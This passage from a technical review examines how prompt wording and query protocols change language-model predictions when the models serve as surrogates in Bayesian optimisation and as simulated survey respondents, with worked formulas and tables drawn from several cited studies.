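The patterns match how the two systems work. OpenThai-SystemOne puts the text and all the questions into one sequence, and each answer depends on the questions before it. Adding questions at the end therefore doesn't change the earlier answers, but a repeated question can get a different answer the second time. Bespoke-Nimble-9B builds a separate prompt for each question but includes the whole list of questions in each prompt, so the order and number of questions affect every answer. In the worst case, reordering moved an answer's probabilities by more than 0.9.

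Feng also sent identical requests three times, and every model running on the project's own machines gave the same answers each time. This is consistent with the evidence of numerical noise, because the test software sent each copy of a model one request at a time, so no request shared the processor with another.

Independence does not measure the quality of a model's answers. Bespoke-Nimble-9B was among the three most accurate models in the test, at 89.1%. A program that ignored the text and gave every answer the same probability would pass all five independence tests. Separate answers can also contradict each other. When Feng asked a question and then its negation, using templates such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", the two "yes" probabilities added up to about one in only 7% of tests. When exactly one of several statements must be true, asking about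 each separately cannot guarantee answers that follow this rule. Allahyar and colleagues advise enforcing the rule afterwards, or asking a single question whose options are the permitted combinations.

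## Language models as surrogates for an unknown function

A measurement at one point on a curve is also evidence about nearby points. Engineers and scientists rely on this when measurements are expensive. They measure a few points, fit a surrogate that predicts the rest, and use its predictions to decide what to measure next. When the surrogate is a language model, the prompt and the query protocol can change its predictions, and so change which point they measure next.

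### How surrogate-based optimisation works

Suppose a company wants the battery design that stores the most energy, but each test takes a day and there is time for only 20. The standard method for such problems is Bayesian optimisation. A model called the surrogate uses the results so far to predict the result of every untested design and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule called an acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The company tests the design with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

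The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, with a correlation that fades as the points get further apart. A common formula for the correlation is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it fades. Take $\ell=1$, and assume that before any measurement every value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an exact measurement then gives $y=2$ at $x=0$, the prediction at any other point is $2k$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-k^2}$.

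| Candidate | Correlation with the measured point | Prediction | Standard deviation | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 2.24 | 3.18 |
| x = 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 3.24 |

The score here is the upper confidence bound, $\mu+\beta\sigma$, which adds β standard deviations to the prediction. With β = 1 the next test is at 0.5, close to the good result, and with β = 3 it is at 2, where little is known. A surrogate that understates its uncertainty will keep the search close to its current best guess.

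Another common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}=(\mu-y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. If the prediction equals the best result so far, the expected improvement is about 0.4σ, so the rule ranks the more uncertain of two such candidates higher.

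Researchers score a search by its regret, the gap between the best possible value and the best value found so far. If the best design stores 860 units and the search has found one that stores 850, the regret is 10. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible value, so studies of it use test functions or precomputed tables of results.

### Putting a language model in the surrogate's place

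A Gaussian process starts with little more than its correlation formula, while a language model can also use text and ordinary facts, such as the fact that prices rarely fall below zero. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) gave open models lists of *x* and *y* values and obtained a probability distribution for *y* at new points. On 10 of 12 kinds of synthetic function, Mixtral 8×7B assigned the true values a higher probability than a Gaussian process did.

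The wording of the prompt changed the predictions even when the numbers stayed the same. Given two data points, Llama 3 70B put about half its probability below zero when the prompt described January temperatures in Montreal, but moved that probability above zero when the prompt described May. In a test on house prices with ten examples, extra columns of numbers improved the predictions only when the columns had descriptive labels.

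In *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to choose settings for machine-learning models, such as the depth of a decision tree. They asked for each prediction several times and used the average and spread of the answers. Across 74 tuning tasks, GPT-3.5 helped most early in the search, when there were few results to learn from.

*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.1 70B and confirmed the early gains. But as a plain predictor, the language model was less accurate than SMAC, a standard tool whose surrogate averages many decision trees, and its uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The Gaussian process had the most realistic ranges. Removing the text descriptions made the language model less accurate and more overconfident.

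### What the optimiser receives

These studies mainly test whether a language model improves the search. Lei and Cooper instead ask what surrogate the optimiser gets from a particular prompt and protocol. They call the model's distribution over answers, given the data, the prompt text and the protocol, the "protocol-conditioned surrogate belief". If this distribution changes while the data stay the same, the optimiser is using a different surrogate. Changing a Gaussian process's length scale has the same effect, but the length scale is recorded as a number, whereas the wording that changes a language model's predictions may be something nobody thought of as a setting.

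With few measurements, many functions fit the data $D$. Lei and Cooper call these the sample-consistent set:

$$\mathcal{H}(D;\mathcal{F})=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: f(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every observed point}\}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is a family of functions, such as all straight lines. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many bell curves pass through them. Lei and Cooper estimated how uncertain the function remains given the data by drawing random members of a family and keeping those that passed close enough to the observed points. The variance of the remaining functions' values at a given *x* measures the uncertainty there.

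Uncertainty alignment is the rank correlation between this variance and the model's own uncertainty across the points. For example, suppose the only measurement is $y=1$ at $x=0$, and the possible functions are lines with slopes −1, 0 and 1.

| x | Values of the three lines | Their variance | Rank | Variance of the model's repeated answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
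| 2 | −1, 1, 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2, 1, 4 | 6.00 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | −3, 1, 5 | 10.67 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |

Each pair of ranks differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 4}{4(4^2-1)}=0.6$$

The model roughly identifies where the data least constrain the function, which is different from predicting accurately. If the true line is flat at 1 and the model's answers average 1 everywhere, its average prediction has no error. A model that answered 1 with complete confidence would also have no error, but it would give no probability to two other lines that fit the data equally well.

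The measure uses only ranks, so it does not capture the size of the uncertainty. Dividing all the model's variances by 1,000 would leave the alignment at 0.6, although the model would then be far too confident. The measure also requires a known family of functions and, as Lei and Cooper applied it, data with almost no noise. Neither is likely in a real laboratory, where a function that passed exactly through every measurement would be fitting the noise.

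Lei and Cooper measured the model's uncertainty by the variance of repeated answers and by the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens. The token measure takes little compute, but it gives uncertainty about the last digit of a number the same weight as uncertainty about the first.

### Hints about the function

To see how hints affect predictions, Lei and Cooper kept the data fixed and varied what they told the models about the function. In some prompts they said that its type was unknown, and in others only that it was nonlinear. In other prompts they named the correct family, sometimes with a hint about the shape or the exact parameters. In one prompt they named a wrong family. The models predicted one point at a time, and the researchers measured both the prediction error and how often the predicted curve looked most like the correct family.

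Both measures improved when the prompt named the correct family and worsened when it named a wrong one. The word "nonlinear" was too vague to improve the fit much, but it could still change the models' confidence. More detail tended to make GPT-4o and Qwen more confident, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B became less confident when the prompt gave a complicated formula.

Lei and Cooper call such hints "effective priors", after the statistical term for what is assumed before seeing the data. They mean only that a hint shifts the predictions systematically, not that the model performs a Bayesian calculation. A model that follows a wrong hint is not necessarily at fault, because the prompt states the family as a fact and a few points may not be enough to refute it. The risk is that the person writing the prompt may be guessing the family.

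Even with no data, the models' predictions could form straight lines or steady rises, and the pattern varied from model to model. Asking a model what it assumes is a poor way to find these patterns. In some trials, the numerical predictions formed a rising line but the model described the trend as unclear, or in one case as decreasing.

#### Accurate, coarse and false knowledge

*LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026), which used newer models that reasoned before answering, supports the main finding but also complicates it. The researchers searched for a lithium-ion battery design using a fast simulation that leaves out some of the physics and a slow one that includes it. They described the missing physics to a language model and asked which of two designs needed the larger upward correction. They built a curve of expected corrections from 24 such comparisons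 and added it to an ordinary surrogate. They then used results from the slow simulation to decide how much weight to give the curve and whether to turn it upside down.

Han and colleagues tested four descriptions on four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared the average regret over the search with that of a conventional surrogate. An accurate, detailed description lowered average regret by 24% to 61%, depending on the model, while a deliberately reversed one raised it by about 20%. With no description and no variable names, the models abstained on all 96 pairs, so the search ran exactly as it would have without the models.

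However, a true but coarse description also raised regret by about 20%. It suggested a rough indicator of where the missing physics matters, based on how much the simplified simulation's output changed between easy and demanding conditions. All four models applied this indicator to every pair and gave identical answers, but the resulting curve had the wrong shape. A correct hint can therefore do harm if it leads the model to judgements the hint doesn't support. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit, because only one of the eight combinations with a coarse or false description was clearly worse than the conventional search after correction for multiple tests.

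The description accounted for 93% of the variance in regret between the 16 combinations, and the choice of model accounted for 2%. These shares depend on what Han and colleagues chose to compare. They included a deliberately false description, which increases the description's share, and used four models from one company, which probably reduces the model's share.

### Separate points or a whole curve

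Lei and Cooper next compared one-at-a-time with joint querying. They gave six models two observed points and told them the function was a bell curve or an S-shaped logistic curve. Some prompts added a warning that the description was "underdetermined", meaning that many functions of that family could still fit. As a control, others added an irrelevant warning about describing food. The researchers sampled 50 answers for each condition.

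With one-at-a-time querying, the relevant warning made the predictions more spread out, especially where the data constrained the function least, while the irrelevant warning changed little. Without a warning, uncertainty alignment was often weak or negative, so a model could be most certain where the data were least informative. The relevant warning improved alignment whether the researchers measured uncertainty from repeated answers or from token probabilities. With joint querying, the relevant warning had much less effect on both the predictions and the alignment.

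The control shows that adding an arbitrary warning is not enough. The model also does not seem to be treating the warning as a general instruction to sound less sure, because its uncertainty rose in the ambiguous regions but fell elsewhere. A harder test would add the same warning to data that determine the function, where any extra spread would be a mistake.

Without the warning, the model's answers formed smooth curves, even though it produced each answer without seeing the others. The smoothness is a sign that the model made the same assumptions each time, and isn't evidence that the curve is right. In the bell-curve task, predictions rarely went above 1, and the model often treated the two observed points as lying on opposite sides of the peak, though the data required neither.

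Joint querying produced curves that were coherent but less consistent with the data. Lei and Cooper checked whether each predicted point could lie on the same curve as the two observed ones. For example, if a bell curve has a height of 0.5 at both −1 and 1, its height at 0 must be greater than 0.5, so a prediction of 0.4 fails. Joint answers failed this check more often, probably because an early mistake affected later values.

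This check evaluates each predicted point separately. Separate answers could all pass without lying on any single curve, so the check does not measure any coherence gained by joint querying. Some of the difference between the two protocols may also come from format, since the separate prompts required a bare number and the joint prompt required a JSON list.

#### Two results that seem to favour asking together

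In *LLM Processes*, Requeima and colleagues compared independent predictions with a chain in which each prediction depends on the values before it. The chain gave the true values a higher probability in every order they tried. But they calculated that probability using the true values for the earlier points, so every prediction after the first used more real data than an independent prediction would. In an actual search, the earlier values would be the model's own guesses, and Lei and Cooper found that errors spread in that situation.

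Han and colleagues provide a more direct challenge. Besides pairwise comparisons, they asked GPT-6.1 Sol to score, from 0 to 1, the correction each of 32 designs needed, and to predict the energy density itself. In the table, regret is again averaged over the search, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the resulting curve and the true corrections.

| What the model was asked for | Number of prompts | Regret | Correlation with the true corrections |
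|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (conventional surrogate) | 0 | 0.078 | |
| Which of two designs needs more correction | 24 | 0.030 | 0.96 |
| Scores, all 32 designs together | 1 | 0.034 | 0.83 |
| Scores, 8 designs at a time | 4 | 0.088 | 0.80 |
| Scores, one design at a time | 32 | 0.081 | 0.68 |
| Energy density, all 32 together | 1 | 0.086 | 0.19 |
| Energy density, 8 at a time | 4 | 0.082 | 0.08 |

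Only the joint scores and the pairwise comparisons beat the conventional surrogate. A score from 0 to 1 has no fixed meaning, so the model appears to have set a new scale in each prompt. When it scored eight designs at a time, the average score was between 0.45 and 0.49 in every group, whether the group needed large or small corrections. Having the model reason before answering did not solve this problem.

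The evidence that joint scoring works comes from a single completion, because Han and colleagues collected the scores once and reused them in all 20 runs of the search. A second completion might give a rather different result, since groups of eight had almost as high a correlation as all 32 but more than twice the regret. The explanation about scales is still plausible and reconciles the two studies, because Lei and Cooper fixed the scale by asking for values of *y* and showing examples of *y* in every prompt. Relative scores have to come from one prompt or from direct comparisons.

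Another option is to ask the model which settings are most likely to be best, instead of asking it to predict the result at each setting. Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*. On four tuning tasks, the value predictions were noisy, and the guesses about the best settings led to lower regret.

### Evidence that arrives in sequence

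An optimiser adds results one at a time, so a surrogate also has to update well. Lei and Cooper revealed 20 observations one by one and, after each, asked for predictions at 41 points in separate prompts. They used six families of functions, ten functions from each, and five ways of presenting the evidence, for a total of 300 runs. Some runs began with the most informative observations, some began with the least informative, and some used a random order. In the other two conditions, they inserted one false observation, either midway or near the end, at a place where a Gaussian process's prediction had the least uncertainty.

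The models' confidence started fairly high, dipped and then recovered. It dipped earlier when the most informative observations came first, and later when they came last. A false observation sharply reduced accuracy, and the models recovered least when it came near the end, because few correct observations followed.

Lei and Cooper point out that new data can only shrink the set of functions that fit, so a loss of confidence cannot come from that set alone. The dip can still be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a curve that passes through 0 at a given point, and 5% each to curves that pass through 10 and −10 there. The variance of the forecast at that point is 10. If a new measurement rules out the first curve, only two remain, but the variance rises to 100. The Gaussian process that Lei and Cooper used for comparison cannot behave like this because they fixed its settings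 in advance, so its uncertainty depends only on where the measurements are.

Sensitivity to order is harder to defend. A Gaussian process makes the same predictions whatever order the observations arrive in, but the language models' predictions could change with the order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats this as proof that a model is not doing exact Bayesian updating, but leaves open how much the deviation matters in practice. Users can sometimes take advantage of order sensitivity. Requeima and colleagues got better predictions by sorting the data by distance to the point being predicted, which is possible only if each such point has its own prompt or its own place in a sequence.

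Lei and Cooper asked for numbers directly, without step-by-step reasoning, so their results may overstate the problem for models that reason first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different positions among ten and recorded the model's stated probability. Reasoning before answering reduced the extra influence of the first position, by about half a decibel for Qwen3, which is a change of about 12% in the odds. The uncertainty interval ran from almost no reduction to twice that much.

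#### When the results make no difference

Some models hardly seem to use the evidence. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models search more than 18,000 genes for those with a strong effect on a cell, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds. In some runs they shuffled the results, so each gene came back with another gene's outcome. On one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 genes with the true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another, the averages were 51.8 and 57.6, respectively.

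The models apparently chose genes using prior knowledge about them. In Lei and Cooper's curve experiments, by contrast, a single false observation spoiled the predictions. A model may have a lot of information about a named gene before any experiment, but it can predict an unnamed curve only from the data it is given. A simple way to check whether the search in a new application depends on the results in the prompt is to shuffle them and see whether it gets worse.

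### Three searches with different prompts

Lei and Cooper then used the language models as surrogates in actual searches, with 10 runs per condition. They used GPT-4o for a mathematical test function, Qwen3.5-397B for tuning a machine-learning model and GPT-5.4 for a battery task. Because each task used a different model, the results allow comparisons between prompts within a task, but a difference between tasks could come from the model.

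#### A familiar function and a disguised one

The first task was to find the minimum of the Branin function, a standard test function with two inputs. SMT's *Branin function*, a page in the manual of a surrogate-modelling toolbox, lists three points where the function reaches its minimum of about 0.398. The prompt described the function only as unknown. Each search began with 5 measurements and ran for 10 steps, each of which tested the best 3 of 80 random candidates.

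With one-at-a-time querying, GPT-4o achieved lower regret than the Gaussian process. Lei and Cooper then moved the function's low points but kept much of its general shape. They also chose starting measurements with values close to the original function's, so that the early evidence pointed to the familiar version. GPT-4o no longer did better than the Gaussian process after these changes. One-at-a-time querying did better than joint querying, and the warning about underdetermined data helped on the modified function.

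This is good evidence that GPT-4o's prior knowledge guided the search. However, the test changed both the function and the starting points, so it does not show how much each change contributed. The model may have recognized Branin from its values, or it may be biased towards surfaces of that kind. Recognition is plausible because *HapBO* (2026) found that a model given the name of a synthetic test function could state its best point exactly. A good result on a famous test function is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a new one.

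The score used to choose the next points is also flawed because it depends on the scale of the measurements. It adds three times the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens to the predicted value. The log-probability term has no units, but the prediction is in the units of the function, so multiplying all the measurements by 100 could change which point comes next. On Branin, whose values range from about 0.4 to 308, this uncertainty bonus can matter only between candidates with similar predictions. Lei and Cooper call the score a heuristic and use the same rule for every prompt, which keeps the comparison between prompts fair but may understate how much a good estimate of uncertainty could help.

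#### Tuning a machine-learning model

In the second task, the searches chose among 128 combinations of ten settings for XGBoost, a widely used prediction method, applied to data on California house prices. Qwen's prompt included the type of task but not the name of the data set. Each search started with results for 3 combinations and tested 20 more.

| Method | Average final regret |
|---|---|
| SMAC3 | 0.0043 |
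| Gaussian process | 0.0087 |
| Qwen, one at a time | 0.0107 |
| Qwen, joint | 0.0108 |
| Random choice | 0.0141 |
| TPE | 0.0217 |

TPE is a standard tuning method that compares where good and bad results have occurred. One-at-a-time querying reduced regret fastest at the start, and joint querying lagged for much of the search, but both ended with about the same regret. The choice of protocol therefore mattered here only if the search had to stop early. SMAC3, the current version of the tool that Rychert and colleagues tested, had the lowest final regret.

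#### Designing a battery electrode

The third task was to choose the thickness and porosity of a battery's positive electrode so that it performed well at both slow and fast discharge. The searches chose from 200 simulated designs, of which 5 were good and 170 were poor. Each search started from 3 results and tested up to 20 more. Lei and Cooper did not test joint querying here. One of the two prompts included what they call a warning, but it contained physics advice rather than a statement that the data were underdetermined. The advice was that low porosity helps at slow discharge and that porosity and transport matter more at fast discharge.

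| Method | Average final regret | Runs that found a good design | Runs that found the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with physics advice | 0.050 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| SMAC3 | 0.057 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4, neutral prompt | 0.131 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

TPE, random choice and the Gaussian process had average final regrets between 0.228 and 0.272. Lei and Cooper write in their main text that both language-model prompts performed best, but SMAC3 had clearly lower final regret than the neutral prompt. The gap between SMAC3 and the prompt with advice is too small for ten runs to show which was better. SMAC3 came this close without the physics advice or any description of the variables, while GPT-5.4 could see the separate results for slow and fast discharge and the formula that combined them.

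The advice seems to have helped GPT-5.4, which fits the findings on hints, but with ten runs per prompt the result could again be due to chance. Han and colleagues give stronger evidence from their own battery problem, because they removed one line of the physics description at a time and ran each version 20 times. Removing the line about thick electrodes and separators, or the one about high current and low temperature, clearly slowed the search. Removing any of the other three made no clear difference.

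### Keeping a conventional surrogate in the loop

Language models tend to help early in a search, while conventional methods make better use of accumulating results. Gupta and colleagues separated these two contributions by giving conventional methods the language model's internal representation of each gene. In nine of ten comparisons with two small open models, at least one of two conventional methods using these representations found more genes than the language model did when it made the choices itself.

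*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tuning a small language model. Conventional methods beat language-model agents when both searched a fixed set of options, partly because the agents had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. The best results came from a hybrid that gave a language model the internal state of a conventional optimiser, and a 0.8-billion-parameter model was enough for this.

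Han and colleagues kept the conventional surrogate too, and their gain was almost entirely in speed. With GPT-6.1 Sol's comparisons, 80% of the searches reached a target of 850 watt-hours per litre after one new compute-intensive simulation, compared with 10% to 15% for the alternatives. After eight simulations, both their method and the conventional surrogate had reached about 860.

A hybrid also has to limit the damage from bad advice. Han and colleagues let the expensive simulations set the weight of the language model's curve, and this can correct advice that is exactly backwards because the weight can be negative. It cannot repair a curve with the wrong shape, which is how the coarse description did its harm. Karagözlü and colleagues reduce the advice's influence on a schedule instead. They multiply the acquisition score at each point by

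$$\pi_t(x)^{\beta/t}$$

where $\pi_t(x)$ is how likely the language model considers that point to be the best, $t$ is the number of tests so far and β sets the strength of the advice. If β is 10 and the model considers one point ten times as likely as another, the first gets 10 times the weight after 10 tests but only 1.26 times the weight after 100. A wrong guess then wastes some early tests without steering the whole search, although with a budget of 20 tests the early ones may be most of what there is.

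## Language models as surrogates for people: simulated surveys and behaviour

Researchers use a language model as a surrogate for people by describing a person in a prompt, asking the model how that person would answer a question, and repeating this for hundreds or thousands of people. Social scientists call the result a silicon sample. It has to reproduce both the spread of people's answers and the relationships between their answers to different questions.

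### Building a simulated respondent

Simulating a survey respondent starts with a persona. Kreutner and colleagues filled in a template with each survey participant's age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, political leaning and interest in politics. A persona can also contain the person's earlier answers. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a service that offers each persona in three versions: a full record of 500 questions and answers, a one-paragraph summary of that record, and demographic facts alone.

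The question and an answer format come next. The model can pick one option, give a probability for every option, or write freely and leave a second model to classify the reply. Researchers can also read the token probabilities directly. Kreutner and colleagues compared such formats on 32 million simulated answers to four American and German surveys. They measured the share of simulated answers in each subgroup that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Compared with asking for a single choice, asking for a probability for every option lowered this share by 6 to 17 percentage points on three of the surveys. Reading token probabilities raised it by 15 and 19 points on the two German surveys and lowered it by 5 points on one of the American ones.

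The order of the options matters too. In earlier work by the same group, Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

Finally, the researcher needs a rule for turning many answers into a result. Even a small study involves a lot of choices:

| Step | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three candidates | 3 |
| Temperature | 0 or 1 | 2 |
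| Persona | Demographics, summary or full record | 3 |
| Query protocol | One at a time, joint or sequential | 3 |
| Answer format | One choice, stated probabilities or free text | 3 |
| Order of options | Original or reversed | 2 |
| Final scores | Raw, or rescaled to known population figures | 2 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 648 configurations, and a researcher could justify almost any of them.

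### How far the results move

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. The first study used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One scale has six items on the belief that people get what they deserve. On the other, participants rated their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

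Cummins varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the eight items went into a single prompt, one prompt per scale or one prompt per item. Nine models with two or four settings each gave 28 combinations. With three levels of demographic detail and three ways of dividing the items, there were 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

| Criterion | Human benchmark | Simulated samples |
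|---|---|---|
| Ranking people on just-world belief (rank correlation) | 1 would be perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking people on gut feelings (rank correlation) | 1 would be perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the real distribution, just-world belief | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance from the real distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

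(The distance is how far scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, as a share of the scale's length. The human benchmark for it compares random halves of the 85 people, and the simulated range leaves out the most extreme 5% of configurations.)

No configuration did well on every criterion, since none scored above 0.40 for ranking people on one scale or above 0.22 on the other. Configurations that did well on one criterion did not reliably do well on the rest. Those that ranked people better on just-world belief tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the scales. Detailed demographics improved the rankings, but newer models were not generally better.

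Small changes in settings could greatly change the correlation between the scales. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with detailed demographics and one item per prompt, gave a correlation of 0.24, almost exactly the human value. At temperature 0.5 the correlation was 0.00, and at 1.5 it was −0.18. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a correlation among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1. But random sampling of tokens can't explain the whole range, since correlations also ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0.

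The human benchmark is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the 85 people at random and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulated samples. One configuration, GPT-5 nano with no demographic information and a separate prompt for each scale, had a smaller error than the human half in 89% of splits.

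Cummins remarks that leaving out demographics defeats the purpose of a silicon sample. The result is probably also luck, because all 85 simulated people had the same prompts and the two scales were sent in separate calls, so only chance could link one person's two scores. Predicting one human half's correlation better than the other half does is also easier than it sounds. The two halves' correlations fall about equally far on either side of 0.26, so a fixed guess of 0.26 has only half the error.

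In the second study, Cummins repeated a 2023 demonstration by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model gets most of a person's answers from the 2016 American National Election Studies and predicts the one left out. The test is whether the simulated answers are as strongly associated with the other variables as the real answers are. In the original GPT-3 data, the simulated and real strengths of association had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 respondents. The 53 that produced enough usable answers gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

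The top figure comes from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5. It must be based on fewer than 100 complete respondents, because configurations with at least 100 reached only 0.78. The range is wide even without this figure. In the first study, the same model at the same temperature, with full demographics, ranked in the bottom third for recovering the correlation between the two scales.

### Several questions for the same person

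A person's answers are related to one another, so the query protocol affects whether simulated people resemble real ones. This differs from grading unrelated comments, where one comment should not affect another's grade.

Suppose that half the people who fit a certain persona support two policies and the other half oppose both. A model with perfect knowledge of this group would give each policy a 50% chance of support. If each policy is asked about in a separate query, the two answers are independent draws, so a quarter of the simulated people support both policies, a quarter oppose both and half support only one. The level of support for each policy still matches the real group's, but the two answers are no longer correlated.

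In general, the covariance of two answers has two parts, where $X$ is the persona:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[Y_1\mid X],\,E[Y_2\mid X]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid X)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between personas, for example between liberals and conservatives. The second comes from differences among people with the same persona, and separate prompts set it to zero. A more detailed persona makes the second part smaller. Joint or sequential querying allows the model to produce it, but not necessarily in the right amount.

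People also answer questionnaires in order, and earlier questions change later answers, as in the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore. Sequential querying most closely imitates a telephone interview, in which respondents don't know what questions are coming. Joint querying is more like a paper form, where they can read ahead.

Kreutner and colleagues compared all three protocols by using ten open models to simulate people's feelings towards social groups. They divided participants by gender, race and ideology and compared each subgroup's simulated ratings with its real ones. The table gives the average distance between the two distributions for six of the models, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

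| Model | One at a time | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.73 | 13.56 | 14.18 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.21 | 13.68 | 13.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.17 | 14.26 | 14.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 12.21 | 11.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.18 | 15.59 | 13.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.39 | 17.62 | 16.48 |

Joint querying came closer to the real distributions than one-at-a-time querying for eight of the ten models, and sequential querying came closer for nine. For Llama 3.3 70B, joint querying reduced the distance from the real distributions by about 8%. Accuracy in predicting individual people's ratings barely changed. The same model missed a person's rating by an average of 17.9 points with one-at-a-time querying, 17.7 with joint querying and 18.2 with sequential querying.

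The largest gain was on feelings towards gay men and lesbians. When the context included the other groups, Llama's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, where more of the real answers were. The improvement may therefore come from how the model uses the scale rather than from better modelling of how one person's attitudes relate to each other. The two measures can't show which explanation is right because they don't assess the relationships between answers.

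#### Grouping related questions

In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted real people's answers to four large surveys from each person's profile and some of their other answers. To make better use of the links between questions, they put questions on similar topics into one prompt and ordered them from easy to hard, counting a question as easy if the person had already answered a similar one.

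The method had a lower average error than separate prompts in all 48 combinations of survey, model and number of references, and higher accuracy in 46. The gains were usually a few points. With one reference per question, for example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 49.1% to 53.0%. The method also used 58% fewer prompt tokens on average. Grouping the questions at random lowered accuracy more than removing any other part of the method.

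It's unclear whether the models benefited from their own earlier answers. All the questions in a group share their references, so a prompt with eight questions and one reference each contains eight of the person's real answers, while a separate prompt contains one. Additional real answers help even without grouping. Going from one reference to three in separate prompts raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the US General Social Survey from 49.1% to 55.3%, although the two tests may have included different respondents. Grouping questions with one reference each raised accuracy only to 51.7%. A fairer comparison would give each separate prompt all the references that the group shares.

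The easy-to-hard order also differs from the order in which people answered the survey, so the experiment tests a way of predicting answers but does not show whether models reproduce the effects of question order on people.

### Averaging many simulated decisions

A joint prompt can do much more harm when the goal is an average. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) had five models predict how often visitors to an online shop buy a product or add it to their cart. The models were given a record of each browsing session, including how long the shopper viewed the product and which others they looked at. The test covered 1,000 products from each of two public data sets, Coveo and YooChoose.

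In one version, the model judged 80 sessions per product in separate prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. In another, all 80 sessions went into one prompt, and the model again gave 80 probabilities. Using a single prompt made the ranking of products less accurate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and outcome. The average rank correlation with the actual rates fell from 0.28 to 0.13 for Coveo cart additions, from 0.30 to 0.14 for Coveo purchases and from 0.42 to 0.32 for YooChoose purchases. Yet the two versions gave similar predictions for individual sessions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.93.

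A small error shared by all the answers in a prompt can produce this result, just as correlated predictions made the total sales of 20 shops less certain. For $n$ answers with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect, and use it when they interview people in clusters, such as several households on one street. With 80 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95, so the 80 answers give about as much precision as 16 independent ones. Adding more answers to the same prompt hardly helps, because as $n$ grows the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, which here is the variance that 20 independent answers would give.

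On Coveo, the correlation between a model's predictions for the same product was between 0.011 and 0.021 with separate prompts, and between 0.035 and 0.114 with a shared one. Some correlation is useful, because sessions for a popular product should look more promising than sessions for an unpopular one, but the increase with a shared prompt is harmful.

To see how much a shared prompt can distort the results, suppose individual predictions have a variance of 1, of which 0.015 reflects real differences between products. The prompt adds a random shift with a variance of 0.05, which moves all the predictions for a product together.

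| | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Useful variance in a product's average | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Noise from the 80 separate sessions | 0.985/80 = 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Noise from the shared shift | 0 | 0.050 |
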